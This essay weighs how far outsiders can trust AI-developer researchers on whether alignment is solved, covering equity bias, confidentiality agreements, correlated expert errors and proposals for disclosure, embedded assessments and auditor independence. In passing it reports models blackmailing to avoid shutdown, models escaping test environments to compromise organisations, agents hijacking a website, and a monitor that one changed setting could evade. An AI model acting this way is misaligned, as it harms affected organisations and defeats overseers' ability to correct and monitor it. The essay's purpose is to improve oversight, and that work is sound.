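Suppose a journalist asks two experts whether alignment is solved, and each must answer yes or no. One is a professor with no stake in any AI company. The other works for an AI developer and owns a lot of its equity.

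Suppose a professor has a 0.9 probability of saying alignment is solved if it is, and a 0.2 probability of saying so if it isn't. Her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. For an employee, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.5, because his stake leads him to read ambiguous results favourably or keep his doubts to himself. His endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9.

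The employee's doubt is slightly stronger evidence than the professor's. The professor says "unsolved" with probability 0.8 if alignment is unsolved and 0.1 if it is solved, so her doubt counts 8 to 1 against the claim. The employee says it with probabilities 0.5 and 0.05 respectively, so his doubt counts 10 to 1 against it.

| Answer | Weight | A listener who started at 50% moves to | A listener who started at 10% moves to |
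|---|---|---|---|
| Professor says "solved" | 4.5 to 1 for | 82% | 33% |
| Employee says "solved" | 1.9 to 1 for | 66% | 17% |
| Professor says "unsolved" | 8 to 1 against | 11% | 1.4% |
| Employee says "unsolved" | 10 to 1 against | 9% | 1.1% |

The employee's doubt is a statement against interest, meaning that it harms the speaker if people believe it. American courts use a similar idea. They normally exclude second-hand statements, but they admit one if the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to her that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

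A warning from someone who gave up equity by leaving a company is good evidence that they are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested equity when he left Anthropic, so it is hard to doubt that he meant his warning, but giving up the equity didn't make him better at forecasting.

For the employee's doubt to outweigh the professor's, he must also be less likely than she is to raise a false alarm. If he too would wrongly call a solved problem unsolved 10% of the time, his doubt would be only 5-to-1 evidence that the problem is unsolved. An outsider who thinks that some employees profit from sounding alarmed should lower that ratio further.

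### What silence reveals

Most employees never say publicly whether they think alignment is solved. Suppose a developer has ten alignment researchers, and each has a 0.6 probability of privately doubting that alignment is solved if it is unsolved, and a 0.1 probability if it is solved. Suppose half of those doubters would speak up.

If alignment is unsolved, each of ten researchers has a 30% chance of publicly doubting that it is solved, so the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If alignment is solved, the chance that all ten keep quiet is about 60%. Their silence is therefore about 21 times as likely if alignment is solved, which would raise a listener's confidence that it is solved from 10% to 70%.

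If only 2% of doubters would speak, all ten would probably keep quiet whether or not alignment was solved, and their silence would favour "solved" by only about 1.1 to 1. The same listener's confidence that alignment was solved would rise from 10% to 11%.

The economist Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) why silence is normally revealing. Imagine ten sellers, one at each quality level from 1 to 10, who can prove the quality of their goods but can't fake it. If nobody offers proof, buyers assume an average quality of 5.5, so everyone with goods of 6 or better gains by proving it. Buyers then assume that the remaining goods average 3, so the sellers with 4 and 5 come forward as well. This continues until only the seller with the worst goods has nothing to gain by offering proof.

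A developer that claimed to have solved alignment but withheld its test results would invite the same suspicion. The suspicion would be weaker than in Milgrom's market, though, because developers sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Their test results might help someone build a weapon, which is rarely a risk with evidence about ordinary goods.

If employees can criticize their company freely and few do, there are probably few critics. A secret non-disparagement agreement makes this inference unreliable, because outsiders don't know what employees would lose by speaking. Someone who believed in 2024 that half of OpenAI's doubters would speak, when really 2% would, could have become 70% confident that there were few doubters, on almost no evidence.

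Even a slight suspicion of a secret agreement makes researchers' silence much weaker evidence. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that an agreement has cut the share of doubters who speak from half to 2%. The silence of all ten researchers then favours "solved" by less than 6 to 1 instead of 21 to 1. If she thinks the chance is 50%, it favours "solved" by only 1.7 to 1. A company that has never silenced anyone therefore loses most of the benefit of its staff's silence once outsiders learn that its competitors have used secret agreements.

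When only one of ten researchers doubts publicly, the overall evidence also depends on how likely the others would be to voice any doubts. On the same assumptions, her statement counts 6 to 1 against "solved", however many doubters the company has intimidated, but the weight of her nine colleagues' silence varies. If half of doubters speak up, that silence outweighs her statement, and the overall evidence favours "solved" by about 2.6 to 1. If only 2% do, the silence is almost no evidence, and the overall evidence is about 5.5 to 1 against. Companies that respond to a critic by pointing out how few colleagues have joined her are therefore making a fair argument only if those colleagues could have done so safely.

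Former employees who talk still choose what to leave out. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), a former junior employee says he favoured emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them didn't violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. A lack of technical criticism in such a memoir therefore doesn't show that its writer had none.

### When a hundred experts agree

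The judgments of researchers at the same developer are not independent evidence, because people who share data, tools and managers also share mistakes. If a hundred of them signed a statement that alignment was solved, and each signature had a likelihood ratio of 1.9, it would be absurd for an outsider to multiply the ratios as if the signatures were independent. Doing so would make even an extreme sceptic practically certain.

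Statisticians describe how closely errors are connected with a correlation, r, which is 0 for unconnected errors and 1 for identical ones. If the errors of n experts correlate at r, averaging their estimates is only as accurate as averaging those of this many unconnected experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to stray from the truth. If each expert's error has variance v and the errors are uncorrelated, the average of n experts' estimates has variance v/n, because the errors partly cancel out. If the errors correlate at r, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because the shared part doesn't cancel.

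If the correlation between experts' errors, r, is 0.3, a hundred experts count as about 3.3 independent ones. Ten count as 2.7, so the other ninety add little, and no number of further signatures could raise the total above 3.4. Where the signatories work matters more. If fifty came from each of two companies, and errors correlated at 0.3 within a company but only 0.1 between companies, the hundred would count as almost five independent experts.

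The equivalent of 3.3 independent endorsements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, would count about 8 to 1 in favour of the claim. Three professors with no stake and no connection to one another would count about 91 to 1. Both estimates apply a formula for averages to yes-or-no answers, so only the general size of the gap between them deserves much confidence.

Shared AI tools may be increasing the correlation. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after resigning from OpenAI, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude now did most of the transcript reading, and that automated audits were the best measure of alignment his team had. In these audits, one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a separate model judges the result. If the judge consistently misses some kind of misbehavior, every researcher who relies on it may miss it too.

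A reader commenting on Leike's post argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Research done by one model, or by a few closely related ones, loses much of that protection, the reader said.

### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered what a layperson can do when experts disagree about something she can't judge herself. He identified five kinds of evidence:

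1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
2. whether other experts agree
3. what people qualified to assess experts think of them, including those who award their credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

A layperson who cannot follow two experts' arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other changes the subject. This is useful evidence, but it also favours people who are simply good at debating.

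Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. If they would repeat a false claim as readily as a true one, their agreement is no further evidence for the claim. David Coady objected in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that followers may have shown good judgment in choosing whom to follow. If a hundred researchers trust one colleague's test for deception, an outsider at least learns that a hundred informed people found the colleague credible.

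Finnur Dellsén argued in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020) that experts serve the public better when they weigh the evidence themselves instead of deferring to one another, because laypeople can then learn more from their agreement. This is difficult in large research teams, where nobody has time to check everything and it is usually sensible to defer to the colleague who ran a test. A researcher who signs a joint statement could help readers by saying which of its claims she has checked herself.

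Outsiders can't easily use track records to judge claims about alignment. Goldman pointed out that a layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse arrives on the predicted day. A prediction that a method will align superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) can't be tested that way until such a system exists, and by then a wrong answer might be disastrous. Outsiders have to rely on researchers' smaller predictions, such as how the next model will behave.

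### What developer staff say about whether alignment is solved

Prominent alignment researchers at AI developers do not currently claim that alignment is solved. They differ mainly in how hopeful they are.

Leike wrote his post around the start of 2026, while working on alignment at Anthropic. He said he was more optimistic than he had ever been. Anthropic's audits had found large improvements over six months of 2025. Simple changes to training had also reduced one type of misbehaviour, which had included blackmail to avoid being shut down, to "essentially 0". But he warned that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models did. He considered aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. His plan was to build an AI system that does alignment research as well as people do, make sure it is trustworthy, and let it work out the rest.

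His colleague Evan Hubinger had published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in late 2025, adapting it from a document for Anthropic's staff. Hubinger also thought current models were "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about later ones. He worried most about training models by trial and error to achieve long-term results, such as running a profitable business. Such training rewards a model for gathering resources and power, and a model with long-term aims of its own might behave well in training only to keep training from changing them. Developers had done little training of this kind, so he thought the absence of disaster proved little.

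By September 2026 the public statements had become gloomier. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Within days, Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

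Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gave a similar assessment in November. Speaking as a private citizen, he thought no single current approach was more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

These doubts deserve considerable weight by Goldman's test of interests, because the researchers' employers would rather hear that the problem is solved. Some of the admissions are also very specific. Leike conceded that his team had spent a good part of 2025 on methods for supervising AI on tasks that are hard to grade, had made little progress, and didn't really know why. Outsiders would probably never have learned this if he had left it out.

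In July 2023, Jan Leike was leading OpenAI's attempt to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years by building an automated alignment researcher (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). He told 80,000 Hours around then that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". Because he was optimistic before he joined Anthropic, equity in Anthropic is less likely to have caused his optimism, although he worked for a developer both times. The four years end in mid-2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

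Leike has also erred towards pessimism. Early in 2025 he was worried enough about misbehaving models to write an internal memo, which he later said "didn't age well". After he published his more optimistic post, Anthropic's models broke out of test environments and compromised at least three organisations. These incidents don't refute him, since he had called the problem unsolved and his near-zero figure covered one type of misbehaviour, but they suggest that outsiders should read such a figure narrowly.

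Hubinger's record is easier to check because he gives numerical estimates of the risks he fears. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that training ever larger models to predict text would by itself cause catastrophe. By late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%, because larger models had shown little sign of the problem. He had put the danger from long-term, trial-and-error training at 20–25%. That forecast remains untested, and a sceptic may object that good behaviour so far can't count against it, but Hubinger did specify what kind of training would test it.

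Hubinger and Leike, both at Anthropic, agree on the central point, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they have influenced each other. Hubinger thanked Leike and 18 other people for discussing or commenting on his document. Pachocki's agreement adds more, since he works for a competitor and studies different models. Ryan Greenblatt likewise said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that much would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability. He works at Redwood Research, an outside group, though it has done joint work with Anthropic.

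Useful opinions of these researchers from qualified outsiders are harder to find. AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, recommends paying attention to Leike because he helps judge whether the technical problems "have in fact been solved". This is a reason to care what he thinks, but not to believe he is right.

### Which way the bias runs

Some prominent outsiders sound more hopeful than people at AI developers, which suggests that equity alone does not determine how optimistic developers' staff are. Transformer reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the research groups Redwood and FAR.AI, quit his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario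 Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

These people are not a representative sample, and Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction. Other outsiders, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, are much gloomier than the Anthropic staff quoted here. Still, the examples are hard to reconcile with a rule that employees always understate danger.

A developer may benefit more from the belief that AI is a serious danger, which careful people can solve only if they keep building advanced AI, than from the belief that AI is safe. Leike's plan depends on models capable enough to do his team's job. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself because the company saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei told a critic that Anthropic could raise the whole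 industry's standards much more effectively from the frontier.

Each of these researchers may be right, but an outsider should be most careful about the step from "this is dangerous" to "so we should keep building it", because the researchers' jobs depend on that step. This can bias even those who joined a company to prevent a catastrophe. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Hubinger's post is reassuring here because he supports handing research to AI but also gives several reasons why people must keep working on the hardest problems themselves.

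The pressure towards optimism is probably also stronger for particular incidents than for the distant future. After Claude broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this letter, which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included in a list of its failings. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better. He also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as supporting SB 53 and delaying a model, and Mowshowitz agreed that these were large.

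An employee could therefore be speaking quite freely when saying that superintelligence might kill everyone, but a colleague, or even the same employee, deserves more suspicion when describing last month's incident as harmless.

### Warnings as marketing

The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, regards AI companies as flawed messengers about the danger of their own products. In Newton (2026), *The AI safety vibe shift*, he writes that people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame and regulatory capture, or steering new rules to suit themselves. For example, a company might use frightening language to promote rules that it can afford to follow and a smaller competitor can't. Newton still thinks the public should take the warnings seriously.

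If alarm is profitable, an employee who doubts that alignment is solved is no longer speaking against his own interest. Suppose he would say "unsolved" with probability 0.8 if alignment is unsolved and 0.3 if it is solved. His doubt should then shift the odds against the claim that alignment is solved by a factor of less than 3, compared with 10 in the first example.

The charge that these warnings are advertising fits some statements better than others. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published Pachocki's essay alongside a post about the research its AI agents were doing. A warning that machines may soon improve themselves could easily strike a customer as a boast. But Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI's main way of catching misbehaviour, monitoring the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, was becoming less reliable, which is hard to explain as advertising to customers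 such as banks.

Hubinger's history also counts against the marketing explanation. Newton notes that Hubinger gave similar warnings in a 2022 talk, before Claude existed. The warnings were also awkward for Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. In October 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno asked Amodei how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*.

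Outside critics have interests too. Yudkowsky and Soares (username So8res) wrote a bestselling book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. They were giving away 1,000 electronic copies when they marked its anniversary with a post, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so royalties are unlikely to be the main motive. But people who have spent years predicting disaster would look bad if alignment turned out to be easy, as would sceptics who have built careers on calling the danger hype if it turned out to be real. Outside evaluators may depend on developers for access or on donors who are worried about AI.

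The same calculation applies to critics. Suppose a committed pessimist would say "unsolved" with probability 0.98 if alignment is unsolved and 0.8 if it is solved. Her doubt counts only about 1.2 to 1 against the claim that alignment is solved, because she would probably have expressed it anyway. If she announced that alignment was solved, her endorsement would count 10 to 1 in favour, more than twice as much as the professor's in the first example. A developer that wanted to convince the public would therefore do better to persuade a critic such as Yudkowsky than to collect another thousand signatures from its own staff.

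### What outsiders can and can't check

The best reason to listen to employees is that they can examine evidence outsiders cannot. Leike reported, for example, that Anthropic had found training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. When the company removed the data, the model became less aware of tests and less prone to misbehave. This is useful evidence that the model's good behaviour was not caused by its awareness of tests, and only someone with access to the training data could have produced it.

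Many of these employees also entered the field because they feared what AI might do. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, where he led research into the stakes of advanced AI. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. It would be strange to treat his opinions as worthless once he changed employers, since he still had the same knowledge. However, he disclosed that he had shown the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, although he was speaking only for himself.

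Readers can examine each step of some arguments without trusting the author or knowing who it is. Hubinger, for example, argued that people can correct today's models because they can still tell good behaviour from bad, and that this success is poor evidence about models whose work nobody can check. Dismissing that argument because of Hubinger's employer would be a mistake. The same is true of an optimistic argument, such as Leike's claim that developers can adapt their safeguards gradually because models are improving gradually.

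Arguments usually rest on facts, though, and outsiders often can't check those facts. Readers can judge whether a near-zero rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's audits would justify optimism, but they can't easily confirm that the rate was near zero, that the scenarios were realistic, or that no less flattering test went unreported. A claim to have solved alignment would probably combine a public argument with a lot of confidential evidence, so an outsider who found no flaw in the reasoning would still have to decide how far to trust the people who supplied the results.

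OpenAI's monitoring of its models illustrates why a claim based on confidential evidence is more credible when it goes against the employer's interests. The company has hidden its models' full written reasoning from users since it released its first reasoning model. Pachocki said that hiding the reasoning stops competitors from copying it and protects it from pressure to look good, which could make it less honest. Outsiders could therefore do little to check his statement that monitoring was becoming less reliable, but they had good reason to believe it because it was bad news for OpenAI. If he announced next year that the problem was fixed, they would have less reason to believe him, because the news would suit OpenAI and they would be no better able to check it.

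## What would make judgments by developer staff more trustworthy?

Developers could avoid some of the guesswork about researchers' motives and evidence by changing how they pay them and what they let them say, and by letting outsiders repeat their tests. Other institutions have long had to decide how far to trust experts with a stake in the answer, and several let such experts speak but don't let them take part in the decision.

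### How other bodies decide who may judge

Accountants who audit listed American companies face some of the strictest independence rules. Under SEC regulations, an accountant on an audit is not independent if she, her spouse or her dependants own even one share in the client. Her firm's fee may not depend on what it finds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that audit firms must also report in writing every year any relationship that might reasonably affect their independence, and that senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a top financial job at a client.

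No employee of an AI developer could meet that standard, but nobody expects a company's own accountants to meet it either. They prepare the accounts because they know the business best, and outside auditors check their work.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more flexible because the best specialists on a drug have often worked with its maker. Members of its advisory committees report their finances to the agency confidentially. A member who could gain or lose financially from a decision normally cannot take part in it. The FDA can grant her a waiver if its need for her expertise is great enough, but it must publish the size of her financial interest and the reasons for the waiver.

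Drug company employees take part in FDA committee meetings without voting. A company's scientists present their data and answer questions, and many committees have also had a non-voting industry representative. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would stop giving company employees those seats unless the law required it.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined votes on FDA drug committees from 1997 to 2011. Members with no financial ties voted in the company's favour about 52% of the time, compared with 63% for members whose only ties were to that company. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias, perhaps because one drug maker's gain is often another's loss. Ties to several AI developers might not remove bias in the same way, because news that alignment was solved could raise the value of every developer.

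The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, considers an author to have a conflict of interest if she would personally gain from a particular conclusion. It can still keep her in exceptional cases, if her contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable, but it must tell the public. The IPCC does not count a strong opinion alone as a conflict, even if an author has warned about global warming for 20 years. It balances such opinions by choosing authors who disagree. Experts at oil companies can comment on drafts without joining the author team.

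Two newer bodies deal with AI itself. The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel that can alert regulators to dangerous models. Its members must be independent of every AI provider and publish a declaration of interests. Companies can give their views through a separate advisory forum. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, with looser conditions. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may have the same affiliation. UN employees can't be members, but the conditions don't exclude employees of AI companies.

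An alignment researcher at Anthropic could therefore qualify for the UN's panel but not the EU's. Financial rules like these can also miss limits on speech. Someone who had sold all her OpenAI shares but was still bound by a secret promise not to criticise the company could have passed the auditors' test.

### Changing what researchers own

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. It shows readers a researcher's financial interests, though it doesn't reduce them. A useful declaration would give the value of her shares as a range, such as $5–10 million, and separate vested shares from unvested ones. It would also cover shares in other developers and shares pledged to charity. The researcher loses some privacy, and readers may still trust her too much, as people did in the coin-jar experiments.

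Selling shares does more for a researcher's financial independence, but often less than it seems. If she has $4 million in vested shares and $6 million in unvested ones, she will still have 60% of her stake after selling everything she is allowed to. She would also have to pay tax on her gains straight away. American officials who must sell investments to avoid a conflict of interest can defer that tax, but company employees can't. If she sells just before bad news comes out, she will have to explain what she knew, though a preset trading plan reduces that problem.

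A developer could avoid most of this by paying its safety staff in cash. If 100 researchers each have $6 million in shares that vest evenly over three years, replacing those shares with cash at today's price would cost the company $200 million a year. A developer worth over a trillion dollars could probably afford that.

Researchers might be reluctant to accept cash instead of equity, because cash would not have grown in value as Anthropic's shares have since 2025. If only safety staff had to take cash, some of the best would move to teams that build more powerful models. Other researchers might be more willing to join, including some doubters who are put off by equity.

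A researcher paid in cash still depends on her employer, because her salary stops if the company dismisses her. Cash pay may not remove her bias either. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents on a flat fee still favoured their own side.

### Making dissent safer

The fear of losing unvested equity is easier to reduce. A developer could promise that if it dismisses someone within a year of their making a recorded safety objection, their shares will keep vesting on the original schedule unless an arbitrator outside the company finds serious misconduct. In the earlier example, a 5-percentage-point rise in the chance of dismissal gave a researcher an expected loss of $300,000. If the arbitrator let dismissed critics keep their shares in four cases out of five, that expected loss would fall to $60,000.

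The company would sometimes have to pay people it had dismissed for good reason, and an employee who expected to lose her job might file an objection as insurance. The promise could also fail in a case like the one at OpenAI in October, where the two sides disagree about whether misconduct occurred. Much would depend on who chose the arbitrator and whether the company had to show her its evidence.

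A written release allowing staff to share opinions on safety would be useful only if it covered current as well as former staff and promised that the company would not sue them, dismiss them or withhold equity over those opinions. Separating opinions from secrets would be hard. "I don't think our test for deception works" is an opinion, but "it missed 48 of the 100 cases we planted" may be confidential. The company could agree to name any specific secrets in a draft article within five working days and otherwise let the author publish. Even then, a manager who disliked the article could find another reason to dismiss the author.

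Separate reporting lines protect researchers from the managers who most want a model released. A safety researcher whose pay and promotion depend on the head of product may hesitate to delay a launch. If she reports to a board committee instead, she can speak more freely inside the company, though not necessarily outside it.

Whom the researchers report to also matters. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, and that people fear for the team's access, independence and ability to detect threats. Distance from the model builders could shield the team from pressure to meet release dates. But global affairs represents Google to governments, so its managers have their own reasons to prefer good news. The team may also learn about problems later than it would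 if it still worked beside the model builders.

Anthropic could let its Long-Term Benefit Trust employ an alignment researcher who owned no Anthropic shares and whom the company couldn't dismiss. She would still need Anthropic's staff to show her their work, and trustees with other jobs might not have time to act on what she found.

An anonymous poll could reveal doubts that researchers are afraid to express under their own names, but in a team of eight, a manager may recognise who wrote which comment. For yes-or-no questions, survey researchers can get around this by having each person secretly flip a coin. Anyone who gets heads answers "I have serious doubts" regardless of what they think, and anyone who gets tails answers truthfully. In a team of 100, about 50 people would report doubts because of the coin. If 60 reported them, then about 10 of the 50 who answered truthfully have doubts,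 which suggests that 20% of the team does. Nobody can tell whether a particular person who reported doubts has them. Even in a team this size, however, chance could easily shift the estimate by ten percentage points, so the method works poorly for small teams.

Polls cost little, but a company can choose a flattering question or publish only favourable results. An outside organisation should therefore write the questions, and the company should agree to publication before anyone answers. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking alignment researchers whether current methods will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready in time. Such predictions would soon give the researchers a track record, unlike general opinions about superintelligence.

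### Letting outsiders repeat the tests

Staff who are financially secure and unafraid to speak can still all be wrong if everyone at the company relies on the same faulty test. Catching the fault takes evidence that doesn't depend on that test, and outsiders can provide it only if they can run tests of their own.

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, an outside evaluator has access like an employee's and usually works in the company's offices. METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitor no longer covered it. It considered the flaw very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR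 also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had tighter limits. METR sent two staff members, who worked with a researcher from Redwood Research (METR, 2026). OpenAI extended their visit from the planned two days to six so that they could deal with gaps in the data. They couldn't question the main model involved, and there were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. For this, the investigators mostly used a model that had played a minor part in the break-in and was therefore a poor source of independent evidence.

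Redwood Research said that its agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal from the investigation about how the agents had behaved that week, but not whether OpenAI had made a repeat less likely.

Since then, both companies have promised more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to giving an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and the same kind of permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Sam Altman then promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Both commitments are voluntary, and their value will depend on the terms.

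For alignment assessments, Charnock and colleagues want assessors to examine the finished model, partly trained versions of it, and a random sample of its training tasks. Assessors could then look for problems like the credential guessing that Anthropic's staff traced to faulty training tasks. They could also create their own examples of deception and check whether the company's test detects them.

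Embedded assessors will learn trade secrets, take up staff time and draw on a small pool of qualified people. An assessor who works alongside the alignment team for two years may start to share its assumptions. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, or having colleagues outside the developer review their findings. They also suggest a waiting period before assessors can take a job at the developer they examined or at a competitor. American law already bars some senior bank examiners for a year from taking paid work at a bank they supervised.

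Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose a narrower review, in which outsiders check whether a developer follows its own safety policy. They consider accounting firms, law firms and evaluators such as METR as reviewers, and suggest that an accounting firm and an evaluator could work together. Some staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have hidden from senior managers, though others may censor themselves.

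Such a review could show that Anthropic ran every test it had promised to run, but not that the tests were good enough. In the most basic version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company would only announce that a review had taken place, which might reassure readers even if the review had gone badly.

### Who pays the assessors and who controls publication

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September that describes several layers of oversight, and they have promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's safety controls work and report to an independent committee of the company's board.

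The companies will aim to have that committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises are voluntary and, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

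If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. This problem arose in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories paid auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had another team recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show how much the change in payment alone mattered.

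AI developers could pay into a common fund and let a neutral body choose the assessors. Developers could then no longer pick someone they trust with their secrets, and the neutral body would need enough expertise to choose well. A developer that disliked its assessor could also leave the fund unless the law required it to stay.

METR avoids direct dependence by refusing payment. It took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, although the company covered about $400,000 worth of AI use. But METR still needed OpenAI's permission for access and will need it for future investigations, so it has a reason not to displease the company.

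Control over publication matters at least as much as payment. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR had more control over its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models. It could publish without the companies' approval, and it told readers that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement is very useful because outsiders can't see what has been removed.

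Amodei has proposed letting a developer remove security details, legally privileged material and commercial secrets, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar limits, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They also discuss a clause that would let a developer block publication altogether. This might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but it would also let the company keep the worst results private.

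Outsiders who have no agreement with a developer remain useful for this reason. According to Nolan, OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site and disclosed the hijacking only after independent researchers found out.

A government could pay for assessments and publish them itself, but politicians may then influence the results. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American government's centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Although this doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, it does mean that a government assessor should declare whom she reports to as well as what she owns.

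### A ten-person panel on whether alignment is solved

Suppose a government asks a panel of ten experts, four of whom work for AI developers, whether alignment is solved. The government should first define "solved", because two members who agree about the state of the research could give different answers if one of them takes the word to mean only that today's models behave well. The panel might be asked whether existing methods would ensure that AI systems much more capable than people still do what their developers intend, including on work that nobody can check.

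Before the first meeting, every member should answer the same questions in writing:

1. What do you and your immediate family own in any AI company, including unvested shares and shares pledged to charity?
2. Who pays you, and does your work depend on a developer's cooperation?
3. Which agreements limit what you can say, and has the company released you from them in writing?
4. Will anyone outside the panel see or approve your answer first?
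5. Which results have you checked yourself, and which have you taken on trust?
6. How likely do you think it is that alignment is solved, and what finding would change your mind?

The table shows one possible panel. Company A has a test for deception that plays a large part in the case for "solved".

| Member | What the report should disclose | Is alignment solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers at company A | They own shares in A and helped to build its test | Yes, yes |
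| One researcher each at companies B and C | They own shares in their employers and have seen only A's published results | Yes, yes |
| Former researcher at A | She still owns shares in A | Yes |
| Government tester | He ran A's test on A's computers | Yes |
| Professor of computer science | She has no ties to developers and relied on A's published results | Yes |
| Outside evaluator | His organisation needs A's cooperation for future work | No |
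| Professor who studies deception in AI | She has no ties to developers and tried A's test on cases she had written herself | No |
| Longtime critic of AI developers | He has predicted for years that current methods will fail | No |

If all ten members vote, the panel finds by 7 to 3 that alignment is solved. If the four current employees give evidence but don't vote, the result is a 3–3 tie. If the panel follows the auditors' rule and also excludes the former researcher with shares, it finds by 3 to 2 that alignment is not solved. The result changes with who may vote, even though no member's view changes, so the government has to settle who may vote before it knows what anyone thinks. The critic keeps his vote because the IPCC distinguishes strong opinions from financial interests, although a large income from books predicting disaster would count as a financial interest.

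The vote count also doesn't show how much depends on one test. The tester and the computer scientist, the two remaining people who said yes, both relied on company A's results. Suppose A reported that its test caught 95 of 100 planted lies, but the second professor found that it caught only 60 of the 100 she had written. The panel should find out why before it votes. Her cases may be more realistic, or she may have set up the test incorrectly, and A's researchers are probably the best people to say which.

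The staff should therefore present their evidence and answer questions, then leave while the panel deliberates. They should also see a draft of the report, because people who have never trained such a model may misunderstand the results. The panel should publish the staff's corrections with its replies, so that readers can see whether the staff fixed a mistake or argued for a more favorable conclusion.

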